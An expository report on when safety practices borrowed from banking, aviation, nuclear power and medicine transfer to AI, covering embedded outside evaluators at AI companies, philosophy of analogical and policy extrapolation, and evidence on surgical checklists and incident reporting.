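# When safety practices borrowed from mature industries fail to transfer to AI

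## What does it mean to borrow a safety practice for AI?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence, and the governments that regulate them, take many of their safety practices from older industries. Developers pay people to attack their models, much as banks pay people to break into their networks. Proposals for testing and licensing AI models draw on the rules for drugs and aircraft. People often defend such a practice by arguing that it has worked for decades in aviation, medicine, or nuclear power, so AI should have it too. That track record can be good evidence or almost none, depending on how the practice worked in the older industry and whether anything about AI would stop it from working the same way.

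In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training that produces them. He wrote that the idea "has precedent in the banking industry", where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff.

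That comparison is historically accurate, since such supervisors exist, but readers will naturally also take it to mean that evaluators will restrain an AI company roughly as supervisors restrain a bank. Supervisors can do this because they see records the bank would never publish, judge those records without owing the bank anything, and report to an agency that can order the bank to change. An evaluator with only a desk in the building would lack all three conditions but look much the same from outside.

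Within days, Gyges (2026) attacked the comparison on these grounds in a newsletter piece, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argued that METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei had named, has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. On closeness, Gyges could quote METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. This is a harsh opinion piece, but its point about authority is hard to dispute while the arrangement stays voluntary.

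In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. It listed independence among the things an evaluator needs, including holding no equity in the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the following month, shows how the access worked in practice. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and could freely publish its top-level conclusions about risk.

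Embedded AI evaluators seem to have been given the access that bank supervisors have, but not the authority. Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings confidential, so secrecy alone does not depart from the banking model. But their agency can act on what they saw, whereas METR relies mainly on publication, so each redaction weakens its influence more. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei's follow-up, proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, which might give them some of the authority they lack.

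The *source field* is the industry or discipline from which a safety practice is borrowed, such as banking. The *mechanism* is the causal steps by which the practice reduces harm. A *supporting condition* is something that must hold for the mechanism to work, such as a bank supervisor having legal power. A *transfer* has happened only when the practice reduces harm in the new field by the same mechanism as in the source field. A *control practice* is any measure meant to keep an AI system within safe bounds, from testing to outside audit.

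### What a mature safety discipline contains

Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* drew a larger comparison. It proposed that the United States regulate frontier models (general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time) the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates and certifies aircraft. Outsiders would test each large model for four kinds of risk: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a release, and companies would have to report serious incidents promptly.

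In aviation, this sort of testing and certification builds on a great deal of engineering. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes plainly describes that engineering in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). Byrnes worked for six years at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flies through the sun's corona. He says he was a colleague of those engineers but not one of them.

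Their work starts from a *specification*, a statement of what a system must and must not do, precise enough to check the system against. For example, a sensor must report a quantity at a set interval, with noise and drift below set limits. The specification applies within an *operating domain*, the stated range of conditions in which the system should work, such as temperatures, vibrations, loads, and people trying to break it.

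Hazard analysis approaches the same problem by starting from the harm. A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm in its surroundings, and the analyst asks how the system could get into that state and what would keep it out. One commenter on Byrnes's essay gives the example of a device that lightning must never strike. Being outside during a thunderstorm is then a state the design has to prevent, even though nobody controls the lightning.

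Next, the engineers need to understand how the system works well enough to calculate its overall performance from the tolerances of its parts. They include the chance that parts will fail, and usually find that they need to add spare parts, safety margins and regular inspections. *Defence in depth* means arranging several layers of protection so that one failure does not cause harm. It works only if the layers fail independently. A *common-mode failure* occurs when one cause or input defeats several supposedly separate parts together.

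In this scheme, a good test checks the engineers' understanding as well as the part. Engineers compare the test's measurements with what their calculations predicted, and a mismatch means they have misunderstood something, even if the part survived. This is how Byrnes's former colleagues could send an instrument into the solar corona, where no rehearsal is possible, and have it work the first time.

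Institutions support the engineering. Standards record what a field has learned so that the next team does not have to learn it from an accident. Investigators work out the causes of failures and near misses. *Red teaming* means having people or programs try to make a system fail before adversaries or accidents do. Independent overseers can refuse permission, and in several industries they ask the operator for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

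These parts depend on one another. An inspector needs a standard to judge against, and a threshold is useless if nobody can measure the quantity it limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's blueprint for regulating frontier models set out its legal structure in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessment bodies that structure depends on, most of which do not yet exist.

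### How developers make a learned system

A *learned system* is one whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data, not from rules that engineers wrote. Nearly all the AI systems now in dispute are neural networks, and Levine describes in *Cargo Cult AI* how they are made. A neural network is a very large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion of them. Training runs examples through the function, measures the error in the output, calculates how a small change in each weight would alter that error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. The computer repeats this an enormous number of times. For a language model, the examples are mostly text and the task is to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model further to behave as they want.

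The engineers understand the training procedure completely, but that does not let them explain the network it produces. They could in principle trace every calculation behind one answer, but the trace would run to billions of steps and would not explain why the network gave that answer. They also cannot work out why a particular weight has the value it does. Two networks built for the same task can behave differently because their training differed.

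Levine's example is a network that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. It did much worse on images from other hospitals, whose machines left different marks on the picture. It had also learned to associate disease with irrelevant things, such as a metal token that staff placed on the patient before the X-ray. Nobody had told it to make these associations, and nobody had written a rule against them because nobody had thought of them.

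### Four ways a borrowing can fall short

A borrowed practice sometimes works. When it falls short, it helps to know which of four things went wrong, because each needs a different fix.

- The practice never worked in its source field, or nobody ever showed that it did. The physicist Richard Feynman complained in 1974 of methods for teaching reading that schools kept using and refining while reading scores fell or barely rose. Anyone who borrowed those methods would have been borrowing a record of use and no record of success.
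- The borrower copied the form without the mechanism. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, and they can look like the disclosures of an audited company. An audit works because somebody else decides what to look at. As Amodei admitted in his September essay, in a line that Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, singled out, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He offered this as a reason for bringing in outside evaluators.
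- The mechanism is there but a supporting condition is missing. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, so that regulators can learn from them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes an incident of May 2026 that OpenAI did not report, and suggests that uncertainty about what the law covers may be part of the reason. A reporting system teaches nothing about events that never reach it.
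- The practice works but supports a smaller claim than the one its users make. Byrnes compares this to a car that engineers have tested on a warm, dry, indoor track. The tests may be excellent. They say little about driving fast in cold rain.

A practice that never worked should be dropped. One that has lost the mechanism that made it work needs to be rebuilt. If a practice lacks a condition it depends on, money or a statute may be enough to supply it. In other cases, the practice itself may be sound, and the right fix is to claim less for it.

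A single comparison can fail in several of these ways at once. Gyges's complaint about METR is mostly that supporting conditions are missing. Whether embedded supervisors make banks safer is a separate question, and precedent cannot settle it, because regulators' use of a practice is weak evidence that it prevents bank failures.

### The phrase "cargo cult"

Critics of empty imitation call it "cargo cult", after *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), Feynman's address to graduating students at the California Institute of Technology. He told them that people in the South Seas had seen aeroplanes land with goods during the war and wanted them to return. To bring them back, the islanders laid out runways, lit fires along the sides, and sat a man in a hut with wooden headphones and bamboo antennas. "The form is perfect," Feynman said, but no planes landed. He thought much research in education and psychology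 similarly lacked a kind of honesty, the habit of reporting everything that might make one's own result wrong.

His story about rats is closer to the subject of borrowed practices than the one about runways. In Feynman's telling, a psychologist named Young tried in 1937 to teach rats to go to the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept going to the door where they had last found food. Young repainted the doors, disguised the smell and covered the corridor, but the rats could still tell which door it was. He finally found that they recognized the place by the sound of the floor, so he set the corridor in sand. Later experimenters kept running rats through mazes but didn't use sand, so they repeated the procedure without the control that made it worth doing.

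Anthropologists are critical of the runway story. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018) traces the term to a colonial news magazine of November 1945, where a resident of New Guinea used it as an insult. Anthropologists then adopted it for a wide range of movements in Melanesia, the islands from New Guinea to Fiji; one scholar counted 185. Typically, a prophet promised that ancestral spirits would bring goods if people lived in harmony and performed the right rituals. "Cargo" could mean tinned food, but also respect, salvation or freedom from colonial rule. Most anthropologists have now dropped the term. They object that it lumps together movements with little in common, that "cult" is insulting, and that the label makes political resistance look like a silly mistake. A minority still defend it as useful for comparison.

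In *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025), Ken Shirriff, who writes about the history of technology, compares Feynman's picture with the historical record. Reports of cargo cults go back to 1919, well before the wartime airstrips, and their followers expected ships much more often than planes. Shirriff suspects that the bamboo control tower came from *Mondo Cane*, a sensationalist 1962 film that played in Los Angeles two months before Feynman's address, though he cannot prove that Feynman saw it.

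He also points out that "cargo cult" has come to mean contradictory things. Feynman used it for imitations that fail, while programmers use it for code that works even though its author doesn't know why. Levine applies it to language models that show signs of intelligence without scientific reasoning. By 2013, when Lindstrom's *Even More Strange Stories of Desire* appeared, critics could use the label for almost anything they disliked.

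In this report, *cargo-cult adoption* means only copying the visible form of a practice without its mechanism or supporting conditions. The term implies nothing about Pacific islanders, or about the motives or intelligence of the people who copy the practice. It does not cover practices that never worked anywhere, or sound practices whose users claim too much for them.

### Neglected engineering or missing knowledge

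People who agree that AI safety falls short of aviation safety disagree about why. Some, including Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, have argued that AI developers are ignoring engineering that other industries proved long ago, and that they could write the specifications and do the tests if they made the effort. Others, including Byrnes, answer that this engineering requires knowledge of the system that nobody has of AI. If the first group is right, the missing supporting conditions are mostly things a company can buy or a legislature can require, such as staff, time and independent inspectors. If the second group is right, the most important missing condition is an understanding of how a trained network produces its behaviour, which a company could not get just by hiring safety engineers from aviation.

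## When does a practice's record in one field count as evidence in another?

The case for borrowing aviation's safety practices begins with the same argument whether AI developers have neglected aviation's engineering or lack the knowledge it needs. A practice made flying safer and AI resembles flying in some respects, so the practice should make AI safer too. Philosophers call this an argument by analogy and have long disagreed about what makes one good. Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a welfare programme that worked in one country will work in another, as do biologists when they ask whether a chemical that gives rats cancer will give it to people.

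### Getting ideas and justifying claims

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) distinguishes between using an analogy for discovery, to suggest something worth trying, and for justification, to give a reason to believe a conclusion. Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning began with an analogy used for discovery. In 1749 he listed twelve ways lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour and crooked path. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory electricity, so he guessed that it would also attract lightning and called for an experiment to find out.

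It is sensible to suggest that AI companies try a practice because airlines use it. But people can easily start citing the same comparison later as a reason to think that the practice is working.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then followed up their reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance, draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations for AI.

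Hatz's central finding is that several uses of the nuclear analogy still work despite the differences critics usually point to. AI has uses across the whole economy, whereas a bomb is one kind of weapon, and software is harder to detect than uranium. Some researchers take concepts from the analogy. One group adapted mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, into a theory about rivals who could each sabotage the other's AI projects. Others take warnings, often from the Baruch Plan, a postwar proposal to put atomic energy under an international body, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. People also find it easier to discuss equally drastic plans for AI because governments once seriously discussed that one.

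This seems right about concepts and about widening the range of options, but warnings probably need more similarity between the two cases than Hatz suggests. The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning about AI only if whatever caused it is present again. Some of the scholars in the review admit that such causes are hard to prove, because there has been only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with a different plan. The review also shows how scholars use the analogy, which doesn't establish how often their lessons are correct.

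Hatz's finding helps least with the works on domestic regulation, which are the closest to everyday AI safety. These works propose that AI developers demonstrate that risks stay below set limits, as nuclear regulators require, and they use the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a model for an AI regulator. Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic, but its case depends on the two fields being alike in the ways that matter, because it proposes to transfer a practice and expects it to work.

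### Which resemblances matter

Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge an analogy, because many of them add no support to its conclusion. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1843 that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion, which would justify counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows a deliberately silly counterexample about swans. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so.

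The philosopher Mary Hesse gave a stricter account in 1966. She pictured an analogy as a table with two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the new case. Resemblances run across the table, and causal relations run down each column. Hesse thought an acceptable argument had to meet three requirements:

- The two cases share some observable properties.
- In the familiar case, the shared features are causally related to the feature that the argument carries over, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation could hold in the new case.
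- Nobody has shown that the new case lacks the essential properties or causal relations of the familiar one. Physicists developed the theory of heat by comparing it to a flowing fluid, for example, and Hesse thought the comparison became unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved.

Each requirement has drawn objections. Mathematicians argue well by analogy about objects that have no observable properties. Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve resemblances and the pull of pointed metal, yet his guess was reasonable. Whether a difference is "essential" depends on what someone is trying to conclude. A box differs from a rectangle in many ways, but a mathematician who knows that a square encloses the most area for its perimeter can still sensibly guess that a cube encloses the most volume for its surface area.

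Paul Bartha's account (2010) deals with that last problem by starting from the conclusion. His first requirement, *prior association*, is that the person making the argument state how the shared features are connected to the result in the familiar case. For the rectangle, that means writing out the proof. The proof's assumptions are the features that matter, so a critic can test the second requirement, *potential for generalization*, by asking whether any of them fails in three dimensions.

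A closer resemblance can weaken an argument. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might have supported simple life. Mars resembles Antarctica more today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold is bad for life, so the extra resemblance counts against life on Mars today.

Testing works on airliners partly because engineers can predict what a test should show, so whether its record there counts as evidence for frontier models depends on whether anyone can make such predictions about a model. Airliners and frontier models are both complicated, expensive products of private companies, and either could kill many people, but these similarities don't explain why testing works. Differences that have no bearing on why testing works are equally irrelevant.

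John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that any general rule can sort good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each good analogy depends on particular facts about the two cases, and people have to investigate those facts separately for each analogy. Bartha's account is still useful to someone who agrees with Norton, because it gives them an idea of which facts to look for.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

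A project in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, gave children extra food and taught mothers how to feed them better. It covered a rural population of about nine million, and malnutrition fell. The World Bank then funded a project in Bangladesh on the same model. *Will This Policy Work for You?* (Cartwright, 2012) recounts that Save the Children found after six years that malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as outside them. The teaching had partly succeeded, since caregivers in those areas knew more about caring for children.

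The usual explanation is that families often gave the child the project's food and passed the child's normal share to someone else. Men did the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and in a sizeable minority of households the mother-in-law ran the women's side of the home, so many mothers who had learned what to do did not control the food.

Cartwright distinguishes three claims that people tend to run together: that a policy works somewhere, that it works in general, and that it will work for us. A randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign people to receive the policy or not by chance, is very good at establishing that it works somewhere. Cartwright uses a simple equation to explain why it stops there:

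*Y* = *a* + *bX* + *W*

*Y* is the outcome for one person, *X* is the policy, *W* is the contribution of other causes, and *a* is that person's baseline. The important term is *b*, which is how much the policy does for that person. It depends on what Cartwright calls support factors, the other things that must be in place before the policy can act, which are the policy's supporting conditions. If the treated group gets *x* of the policy and the comparison group gets *x′*, an ideal trial measures

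*T* = ⟨*b*⟩(*x* − *x′*)

where ⟨*b*⟩ is the average of *b* over the people in the trial. Somewhere else, the average will be the same only if the same combinations of supporting conditions are equally common there, or by luck. For some people *b* may be zero or negative, and a good average can hide them.

The same description can also refer to different things in different settings. In India, food supplied by the project was extra food for the child, but in Bangladesh it often was not. The principle that extra food and better knowledge improve nutrition may well be true in both places. Similarly, an embedded outsider at a bank works for an agency that can order changes, which is not yet the case at an AI company.

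Cartwright and Hardie's *Evidence-based policy* (2012) turned these ideas into a guide for policymakers. Weinberger's (2014) review of the book, also titled *Evidence-Based Policy*, sets out their argument as three premises: the policy worked somewhere, it can play the same causal role here, and the support factors it needs are present here. Even if all three are true, they show only that the policy will help at least some people here, and it could still do more harm than good overall.

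In 1994 California's fourth-grade pupils ranked last among 39 states, and policymakers wanted smaller classes, which seemed to have excellent evidence behind them. CfEY's *Causation in Evidence-Based Policymaking and Education* (2021) describes a 1985 randomised trial in Tennessee in which pupils in smaller classes did better on tests, as earlier reviews of the research had also found. But smaller classes depend on support factors such as extra teachers and rooms, and California was short of both. The policy failed to raise reading scores as it had in Tennessee.

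Weinberger thinks this kind of check is better at ruling policies out than at justifying them. If California has no spare teachers, the plan is unlikely to work. If it has some, but fewer than Tennessee had, the check does not show how much smaller the benefit will be. He also questions how to pick the right description of a cause. Mothers in Tamil Nadu controlled the food, but suppose they also supervised the children. The lesson for Bangladesh could then be "teach whoever controls the food" or "teach whoever supervises the child", and the Indian results alone would not show which is right.

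In the guide *Does this policy work here?*, Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025) ask planners to write out every step between a policy and its result, and to list what each step needs, what could derail it, and what would guard against that. Barbados, for example, taxed sugary drinks to raise prices so that people would buy less, but manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks and did not need to raise prices as much. The guide advises treating a prediction as no better supported than its least supported step.

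### The extrapolator's circle

Following all this advice requires knowledge of the new case, and people usually reason from another case because they lack that knowledge. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of biology and social science, named this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. To show that rats are a good guide to humans, a researcher has to know that a chemical acts in humans as it does in rats, but a researcher who already knew that would not need to study rats.

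It is lazy to assume that two cases are alike until someone finds a difference. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, that this assumption makes an inference easier to defend the less anyone knows about either case. This is a danger with AI, where the lack of known differences may reflect only a lack of research.

Steel proposes *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the mechanism in the case they can study, identify the stages where the other case is most likely to differ, and compare the two cases only at those stages. It helps to choose a late stage that every effect has to pass through, because an important earlier difference should show up there.

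His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It caused cancer in rats, while mice seemed to resist it. People who had eaten it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and researchers could not ethically feed people aflatoxin. So they compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified it very effectively and rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better guide to humans without tracing the whole path to cancer in humans.

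Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that this method has trouble with the cases policymakers care about most. People had already eaten aflatoxin and developed cancer, so researchers were explaining something that had happened. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something nobody has tried in the new place. Suppose bed nets reduced malaria in one country because people hung them over their beds, but people in another country might use them for fishing. Researchers can't tell from the second country's statistics which will happen, because nobody there has a net yet.

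Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately. Researchers could try the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people what they would do with a net. The answers may be wrong, since people misjudge themselves or say what they think will get them a free net, but asking is still better than just hoping people will use the nets as intended.

AI developers have one advantage over the aflatoxin researchers. They can test a practice on a model thousands of times, whereas testing aflatoxin on people can give them cancer. But developers can't test a model they haven't built yet, which puts them in the same position as in the bed-net example. Very rare failures are also hard to rule out by direct testing, because it can take an impractical number of failure-free hours. In both situations, developers have to rely on knowing why the practice works.

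Philosophers still disagree about these methods. *How to Move across the Boundaries?* (陳, 2015) reports Steel's complaint that Cartwright's approach is just simple induction, the assumption that what happened in one place will happen in another. That seems unfair at least to the 2025 guide, which requires local evidence for every step. Reiss argues that asking whether a result from one place is valid in another encourages poor reasoning about the second place. He thinks researchers would do better to start from what they want to know about the second place and gather whatever evidence bears on that. This advice is useful for AI, where a long discussion of aviation can take the place of examining the AI system.

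### Six questions, in order

These arguments suggest a test for anyone who hears that an AI safety practice has worked elsewhere.

1. Did the practice reduce harm in its source field, and what kind of study showed it? If nobody knows, there is no success to carry over.
2. By what mechanism did it reduce harm? Until someone writes out the steps, nobody can tell which resemblances matter.
3. What conditions did the mechanism need? Some will be so ordinary in the source field that nobody there mentions them, like a mother's control over her child's food.
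4. Do the mechanism and its conditions hold for AI? Each condition needs its own evidence, and the best places to look are the steps where AI is most likely to differ.
5. Has anyone tried the practice on AI and measured the result? A good direct test usually counts for more than a long record elsewhere, but only for the systems and failures it covered.
6. What claim is left? It may be much smaller than the one that began the discussion.

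A direct test sometimes makes the comparison unnecessary, and in those cases the fifth question could come first. But people mostly want assurance about rare failures or new systems, and they cannot judge how widely a direct result applies without knowing the mechanism.

These questions narrow what can be claimed for Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators. The banking precedent doesn't settle the first question, and the answer to the fourth is "not yet", because no agency backs the evaluators. On the fifth, METR's work at Anthropic supports only the claim that embedded evaluators can see informative evidence that the public can't. We don't yet know whether they can restrain the company.

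### How good is the record?

"It has worked for decades" can refer to very different kinds of evidence. From weakest to strongest, roughly:

| Kind of record | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation or long use | People in the field value the practice | They may never have checked whether it works |
| Before-and-after study | Harm fell once the practice began | Something else may have changed at the same time |
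| Comparison with similar places that did not adopt it | Harm was lower where people used the practice | Adopters may have been more careful to begin with |
| Randomised controlled trial | The practice caused the improvement among those studied | Other places may lack the supporting conditions |
| Repeated success in dissimilar fields, each well measured | The mechanism survives large changes in its surroundings | People may have counted only the successes |

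Malnutrition fell during the Tamil Nadu project, and anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the whole fall to that project and other nutrition programmes in the area. World Bank evaluators credited them with only half to three-quarters of it. The same weakness in before-and-after comparisons is one reason researchers still argue about surgical checklists.

The number of places that have adopted a practice doesn't show how often it succeeded. Mexico's Progresa programme paid mothers who took up prenatal care and kept their children in school, and one of its original investigators credited it with inspiring similar programmes in thirty countries. According to Cartwright, the programme's founder said that many of the places wanting to copy it would obviously fail, some of them because the clinics that mothers were supposed to attend did not exist.

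A practice's success in several fields is stronger evidence that it will transfer if those fields have little in common, because whatever made it work must be something they share. We still need some theory to say what that is and whether AI shares it too, and evidence about the mechanism behind the practice helps. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four ways of reasoning from animals to humans, using the development of statins as a case, and concludes that an inference is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms are similar.

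The order in the table is only a rough guide for safety practices. Nobody will randomly assign nuclear reactors to go without a containment building, and major accidents are too rare for most trials to measure. Older industries therefore have good practices that no trial has tested. Confidence in them comes from engineers' understanding of the mechanism and from detailed investigation of failures, so anyone borrowing one for AI needs to check with particular care that the mechanism is present there.

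### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and only illustrate how evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a practice's supporting conditions hold for a certain AI system. They then see a test result that would be four times likelier if the conditions held than if they did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

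(0.30 × 4) / (0.30 × 4 + 0.70 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.9 ≈ 63%

Next they learn that AI companies, like aircraft manufacturers, employ thousands of engineers. Suppose this is equally likely whether or not the conditions hold. The 4 in the formula becomes a 1, so a belief of 30% stays at 30%. Ten more similarities of this kind would not change it either, even if the list looked persuasive.

The 63% is only the chance that the conditions hold. Even if they do, the practice could still fail for another reason, such as a derailer nobody thought of. The chance that all the conditions hold also falls quickly as their number grows. If a practice needs three independent conditions and each has an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 51%.

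This treatment has limits. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter identify three types of confirmation by analogy and argue that an earlier Bayesian analysis covers only two. In many real cases, nobody has good grounds for assigning probabilities either, so Cartwright and colleagues grade evidence in words such as "weak" and "strong". For most borrowed AI practices, a starting figure like 30% would be a guess. The useful part of the calculation is asking how much more likely the evidence is if the conditions hold than if they do not, which is what the multiplier represents.

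## How did borrowed safety practices fare before AI?

Medicine borrowed safety practices from aviation years before AI developers did, and researchers have measured the effects on deaths and infections. Hospitals adopted checklists and incident reporting, and English hospitals later tried to copy an infection programme that had succeeded in Michigan. The results ranged from large improvements to no detectable improvement, sometimes for the same practice.

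### Surgical checklists

Pilots have used checklists since the 1930s to prevent accidents caused by human error, according to *Surgical Safety Checklists in Children's Surgery* (Roybal, Tsao and colleagues, 2018). In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) launched a campaign for safer surgery, which produced a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. The checklist has the surgical team pause three times: before anaesthesia, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. *Implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist in Switzerland* compares these three phases to take-off, cruise and landing. At the first pause, the team confirms who the patient is, where the surgeon will operate, what allergies the patient has, and how much blood the patient might lose.

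The WHO tried its surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The WHO estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year. Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks of the results, and almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide later used the checklist or expressed interest in it.

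A much larger test followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, so nearly all of them adopted one within about two years. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared surgery at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted its checklist and the three months after, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After they adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

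The checklists may still have reduced deaths in Ontario. The best estimate was that the odds of death fell by 9%, but the data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. If the drop in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months. The Ontario data seem to rule out anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the WHO study, at least for checklists introduced the way Ontario introduced them.

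One possible explanation is that the WHO study exaggerated the benefit. Both were before-and-after studies without a control group, but the WHO's hospitals also knew that researchers were studying the checklist, and people often work more carefully when watched. The Ontario study covered almost every hospital in the province, including unenthusiastic ones. However, it relied on routine administrative records, which are a poor way to count complications, though more dependable for deaths.

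Ontario's surgical teams may not have really used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these figures were self-reported. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell sharply only among patients whose teams had completed it. That comparison overstates the checklist's benefit, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is probably less likely to complete it.

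Roybal and colleagues surveyed 353 children's surgeons in North America and found a similar gap between using checklists and believing in them. About 94% said their institution complied with checklists, but only 55% thought checklists improved safety. One surgeon, who is also a pilot, complained that many checklists are full of useless information, whereas the cockpit checklist is short. The researchers distinguish between doing the checklist, doing every part of it, and doing it with real attention, and a hospital's compliance figure may measure only the first.

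A third explanation is that Ontario had less room to improve. AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), a summary on the US government's patient-safety website, notes that Ontario's complication and death rates before the checklist were about as low as the rates earlier studies found after introducing one. This explanation is plausible for the province as a whole but doesn't fit the riskier patients well. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate was 1.71% before the checklist, slightly higher than the starting rate in the WHO's hospitals, and 1.58% afterwards. Among emergency patients, it went from 4.51% to 4.12%. Neither fall was statistically significant.

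The patient-safety expert Lucian Leape responded to the Ontario study by recommending that governments fund local efforts to introduce checklists instead of mandating them. South Carolina had already been trying a similar approach. Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths* describes a voluntary twelve-step programme in which hospitals customised the checklist, tested it on a small scale, and had people observe and coach the teams using it.

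Fourteen hospitals finished the programme. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) found that their death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. In the state's 44 other hospitals, the rate went from 3.50% to 3.71%, a change that was not statistically significant. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme, so a statewide trend can't easily explain why they diverged. However, the researchers grouped hospitals by whether they completed the programme, and hospitals that can complete its twelve steps may have better managers, who would have improved other things too.

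Scotland also introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports a study there that linked the checklist to a 37% relative fall in surgical deaths, with no similar improvement among non-surgical patients. But a checklist-based surgery programme in Michigan reduced neither complications nor deaths, so the support of an organised programme does not guarantee success.

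The broadest later study, *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality* (Thomas, Weiser and colleagues, 2019), covered 12,296 patients in 76 countries, including 4,843 who had an emergency laparotomy, an urgent operation to open the abdomen. The odds of death were 40% lower when teams reported using the checklist. That figure is adjusted for patients' age, health and disease, among other things, but hospitals that use checklists probably differ from those that don't in unmeasured ways. The absolute benefit seemed greatest for emergency surgery in poorer countries, which supports the idea that a checklist does more where the risk is higher. But teams reported using it for only 42% of emergency laparotomies in the least developed group of countries, compared with 90% in the most developed.

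Urbach and colleagues complained in 2014 that no randomised trial had shown that the surgical safety checklist works. Such trials now exist and have been favourable, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Mortality trends after voluntary checklist based surgical safety collaborative*, but results in ordinary practice remain mixed. Most likely, a checklist helps teams that use it properly, but ordering hospitals to use one often fails to produce such teams.

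Macrae and Stewart (2019), in *Can we import improvements from industry to healthcare?*, suggest why checklists borrowed from aviation can fall short in hospitals. Aviation crews train together for emergencies and learn standard ways of communicating before they share a checklist. Hospitals often adopt the checklist without the rest of this carefully designed system and hope that it alone will turn a group of people into a team.

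### Incident reports

People who wanted hospitals to adopt incident reporting explained what they hoped for with an example from aviation. If a mechanic finds a defective orange wire in one type of aircraft and reports it, investigators work out what it means, and airlines everywhere check the same wire. Macrae (2015), in *The problem with incident reporting*, argues that hospitals copied the reports but missed most of what happens after someone files one.

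Aviation's reporting systems grew out of decades of investigating serious accidents, so the industry already had people who knew how to investigate a reported incident and get the problem fixed. Healthcare borrowed the reporting systems without a comparable history of investigation, and it concentrated on collecting and categorising reports. Macrae compares the result to 47 four-drawer filing cabinets that British Airways owned in 1989, full of past investigations that the airline didn't have the staff to analyse.

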